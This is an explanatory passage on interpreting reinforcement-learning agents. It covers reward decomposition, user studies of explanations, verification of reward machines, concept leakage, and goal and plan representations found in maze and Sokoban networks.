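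However, knowing what earns a reward isn't enough to predict how the agent will behave. Suppose a robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ can deliver coffee in four steps along a slippery corridor, with a 10% chance of sliding into a decoration, or in six steps by a safe route. The risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.66 and the safe one 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the optimal policy takes the risky route. Someone who read the task as "deliver coffee without breaking a decoration" would probably expect the robot to take the safe one.

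*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested how well people can choose between reward functions. When participants saw only the reward functions, 55% of them did no better than chance at picking the ones that would improve the agent's policy. Three participants made no mistakes, so the task was possible. Most of the others did better when they also saw a score for how well each reward function was aligned with its purpose.

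### Explaining a choice

Splitting the reward into parts can help to explain individual actions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare two actions by subtracting their Q-values component by component. Here is how this might look for the rabbit that avoids a wolf while looking for food, with three extra components:

| Component | Left | Right | Left minus right |
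|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Wolf | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Water | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Shelter | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Effort | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | −3 | +5 |

The rabbit goes left. To shorten the explanation, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of going left add up to 4, so the wolf component's advantage of 6 is enough by itself. They then add the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all the chosen advantages necessary. Because there is only one advantage in the set, any disadvantage will do, and they choose the largest, which is food. The explanation is "left, because the lower risk outweighs the lost food".

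Closer decisions need longer explanations. If the wolf component's advantage were only 3, the explanation would also need water, bringing the total advantage to 5. The lost food alone wouldn't show why both advantages were necessary, because it would only equal the wolf component's advantage of 3. The explanation would also have to include effort, so it would cover four of the five components.

Juozapaitis and colleagues used these comparisons to find faults in agents they had trained to land a simulated spacecraft. Near the landing pad, the penalty for crashing hardly affected the agents' decisions, which depended mostly on shaping rewards, such as those for flying slowly and getting closer to the pad. Another agent predicted large positive values for components that could only be negative. The researchers traced this to their training algorithm, which had produced small errors early on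 that later updates amplified. They would have had trouble noticing this in an undivided Q-value, which can correctly be positive.

### When the values describe another policy

Such explanations can mislead people if the components' values describe a policy that the agent doesn't follow. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world with the method used in HRA, where each component learns as if it alone chose the actions. The agent stopped directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended, so it got neither the treasure nor some gold elsewhere on the map. Its values for walking into the wall included both rewards, while moving up to the treasure would have ended the episode without the gold.

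The component values correctly showed why the agent chose the wall, because the agent chooses by adding them up. But they incorrectly predicted what would happen next. In the same grid world, components that all evaluated the agent's overall policy learned values very close to the correct ones.

Sarsa causes a subtler problem, because its values include the effects of the random actions the agent takes while exploring. Suppose an agent always chooses among four targets, one of them friendly, and hitting the friendly target carries a penalty of 100. If the agent acts at random on 10% of its moves, those random actions hit the friendly target on 2.5% of all moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted penalty from later moves is 0.025 × 100 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 22.5. Every action's "friendly damage" component therefore includes −22.5, even if the agent never hits a friendly target once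 exploration stops.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) found that their own agent, which played a simple strategy game, predicted heavy penalties for damage to its allies even when it attacked enemies. Only 8 of the 124 people in their study noticed, and all 8 had seen the component values.

### What people learn from explanations

None of the participants in Anderson and colleagues' study had taken an AI course. At 14 points in the game, they predicted which of four targets the agent would attack. After each prediction, they saw the agent's choice. Some also saw reward bars (a bar chart of the component Q-values), some saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that affect those values most), some both, and some neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

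People who saw both kinds of explanation, reward bars and saliency maps, gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also gave better descriptions than people who didn't see them. The evidence for saliency maps was weaker.

No type of explanation consistently improved predictions. In two cases where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, all four groups did worse than random guessing. In three other cases, people who had seen both explanations did worst and people who had seen neither did best. Some of the people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, though a simple rule, "attack the enemy with the lowest health", gave the right answer in at least one of these cases. People can therefore describe how an agent makes decisions and still fail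 to predict them.

In later studies, people had the easier task of judging which of two rewards the agent prioritized. Septon, Huber and colleagues tested 127 people on a driving game and 159 on Pac-Man in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, but they come close to displaying the answer, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well. Their agents also trained each component separately, as HRA does. This probably matters less for judging an agent's priorities than for predicting what will happen to it.

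In a similar driving game, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added videos that compared the outcome of the agent's choice with that of its second-best action. One study had 115 participants, who each saw one type of explanation, and the other had 49, who saw several. These are the average shares of correct answers:

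| What participants saw | 115 participants | 49 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour | 31% | not tested |
| Videos comparing two actions | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Comparison videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Of the people who ranked the three explanations, 53% put the combination of bars and videos last, although the two seem to complement each other. The bars show what the agent is trading off, and the videos show what each choice leads to. People's confidence and satisfaction also didn't differ significantly between explanations, so asking people whether they understand an agent is a poor substitute for testing them.

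Reward components may help because they match how people already think about agents. When participants in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) explained a robot's behaviour in their own words, the most common type of explanation referred to features of the environment, their costs, and the trade-offs between them.

Telling people an agent's current subtask has helped less. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had 38 people play a cooking game with an agent made of a manager, which chose among twelve subtasks such as "place onion in pot", and a worker, which carried them out. Participants who received text or speech messages about the current subtask scored 114 on average, compared with 125 for those who received no messages. The difference wasn't statistically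 significant, and the study was too small to detect anything but large effects. People who received the messages as speech rated their bond with the agent lower, at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for those who received none.

One participant noticed that the agent kept announcing one task and then doing another. The messages reported the manager's choice correctly, but the manager chose again at every time step, so a correct message could still be a poor predictor of what the agent would do next.

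### Verifying a property

Some properties follow from the reward machine alone. In the coffee task, only one rule gives a reward, and it applies only in $u_1$. The machine can reach $u_1$ only through the coffee event. So the agent can get a reward only if the coffee event comes before the office event, regardless of the map or how the agent learned. For a larger machine, a program can check this by searching all the states while tracking whether the coffee event has happened.

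Such a search can also find ambiguities in the rules. The office has eight types of event, which can combine in $2^8$ = 256 ways, so a machine with two states has to handle 512 cases. The six rules for the coffee task are ambiguous in some of them. If the agent reached the office with coffee and broke a decoration on the same step, one rule would give a reward of 1 and another would give 0. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by giving the reward only if the agent reaches the office and doesn't break a decoration. No cell on their map contains both the office and a decoration, but the machine has no access to the map.

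These checks cover detected events, which may not match what is actually in the world. If a poster of a coffee cup triggers the detector, the robot can earn the reward without any coffee. The proof would still be correct, since it shows only that the coffee event comes first.

Verifying what the agent will do takes more information. To check whether a robot breaks a decoration on at most 1% of its deliveries, an engineer needs the robot's policy, a reliable labelling function and an accurate world model. A program can then follow the policy through the product MDP and add up the probabilities of all the paths that break a decoration. This is easy with the office's 216 pairs of position and machine state, but a policy that takes camera images has far too many possible inputs to check one by one.

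The answer also depends heavily on the model. Suppose each delivery includes ten steps next to a decoration, and the robot slips into it with a probability of 0.01 per step. The chance of breaking the decoration is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If the model's slip probability is 0.001 instead, the calculated chance is just under 1%, and the robot appears to pass.

More generally, if the model assigns at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, the calculated chance of an event within $H$ steps can be wrong by up to $H\epsilon$. Here the error is at most 10 × 0.009 = 0.09. Over 100 steps the limit would be 0.9, too large to be useful.

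Boyd and colleagues discuss using world models to test agents before deployment, and stress that the models must be faithful enough for the results to carry over to the real world. A modular model can make its faithfulness easier to check. If one part of the model describes slipping, an engineer can measure how often the robot slips and correct that part without validating the whole model at once.

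### Does a module do what its name suggests?

All of this relies on each module containing what its name suggests. Researchers use the term concept leakage for when a part meant to represent one concept also carries other information that later parts use. For example, a module that reports whether a robot has coffee needs only one bit. If it reports a probability to two decimal places, it has 101 possible outputs, which can carry about 6.7 bits. Training could make 0.97 mean "has coffee and the path is clear" and 0.93 mean "has coffee but the path is blocked", while a person would read both as "probably has coffee".

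Lin and colleagues' learned component for filling holes in Gopher mixed information in this way, because it also predicted some of the reward for catching gophers. The "friendly damage" values in Anderson and colleagues' game had a different fault. They were named correctly but described an agent that was still exploring.

A designer can limit leakage by restricting what goes into a module and what comes out. A wolf module that receives only the positions of the rabbit and the wolf can't pass on information about food, unless the food's position is related to theirs. A yes-or-no output has no intermediate values that could carry hidden information. But it also discards information about uncertainty, which a robot with an unreliable coffee detector needs to make good decisions.

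Another safeguard is to train each module on a known target and test it against that target. Juozapaitis and colleagues could do this in their grid world because each component had its own reward function, from which they could calculate its correct values.

Designers can also automate part of this work. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to identify the parts of a reward function's code and rewrite the code to return a separate reward for each. The language model might give a part a misleading name, but a person can read the code to see what that part rewards.

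A third way to check a module is to change its contents and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as you would expect from the module's name. Researchers can also do this with networks that nobody divided into modules.

### A goal representation in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no separate modules for its goal or its map. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

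In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for path length.

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Eleven of these channels had high activations where the cheese was.

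To test whether the channels represented the cheese's location, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred action at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location but also some other information, which a label like "cheese channel" can hide.

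Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked only slightly better than editing one. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

It is also unclear whether these edits changed the network's goal. The channels represent where the cheese is, which is a fact about the maze. After an edit, the network may still have had the goal of reaching the cheese, but with the wrong location for it. Another edit subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. The network then often behaved as if the cheese weren't there, which again suggests a change in its information about the maze. The evidence for a separate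 goal would be clearer if an edit made the network pursue something else while it still represented the cheese's location correctly.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Researchers have found more of a world model in networks that play Sokoban. These networks, called DRC, run their three layers three times before each move. Their training is model-free, but they solve more puzzles when given extra computing time, which suggests that they plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones.

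Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's activations for each square of the puzzle. The probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did much better than similar classifiers that saw only the puzzle, so the network had probably worked out this information itself.

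Together, the predictions for all the squares often formed paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced some paths when they turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the agent by changing the plans inside the network.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plans directly from individual channels, without probes. They examined all 96 channels of one network:

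| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Planned paths of boxes or the agent | 59 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Locations, mostly of targets | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The researchers then erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing the stored information in a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. The other channels therefore matter for planning, but less than the path channels do.

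Part of a world model is visible in the weights that connect the path channels. If a channel for moving right is active on one square, these weights activate it on the next square to the right, where a push would take the box. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations that stop a path and can erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it. Richens and colleagues' method infers transition probabilities from an agent's choices, whereas here researchers could read some of the rules of movement from the network itself.

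Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to get the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 puzzles, to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. They did this by making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as large. Simpler checks showed similar channels and weights in four other trained networks.

The goal and the world model are only partly separate. The targets have their own channels, and the weights between path channels describe how boxes move. But the weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so they also contain a preference for straight paths. The target channels also help stop paths from running past a target, which mixes the goal with the rules for extending a path.

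The path channels combine the two even more closely, because whether to push a box to the right depends on both the targets and the walls. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action in 86% of attempts. Such an edit replaces one step of a plan, whereas a designer can replace the goal itself in a reward machine.
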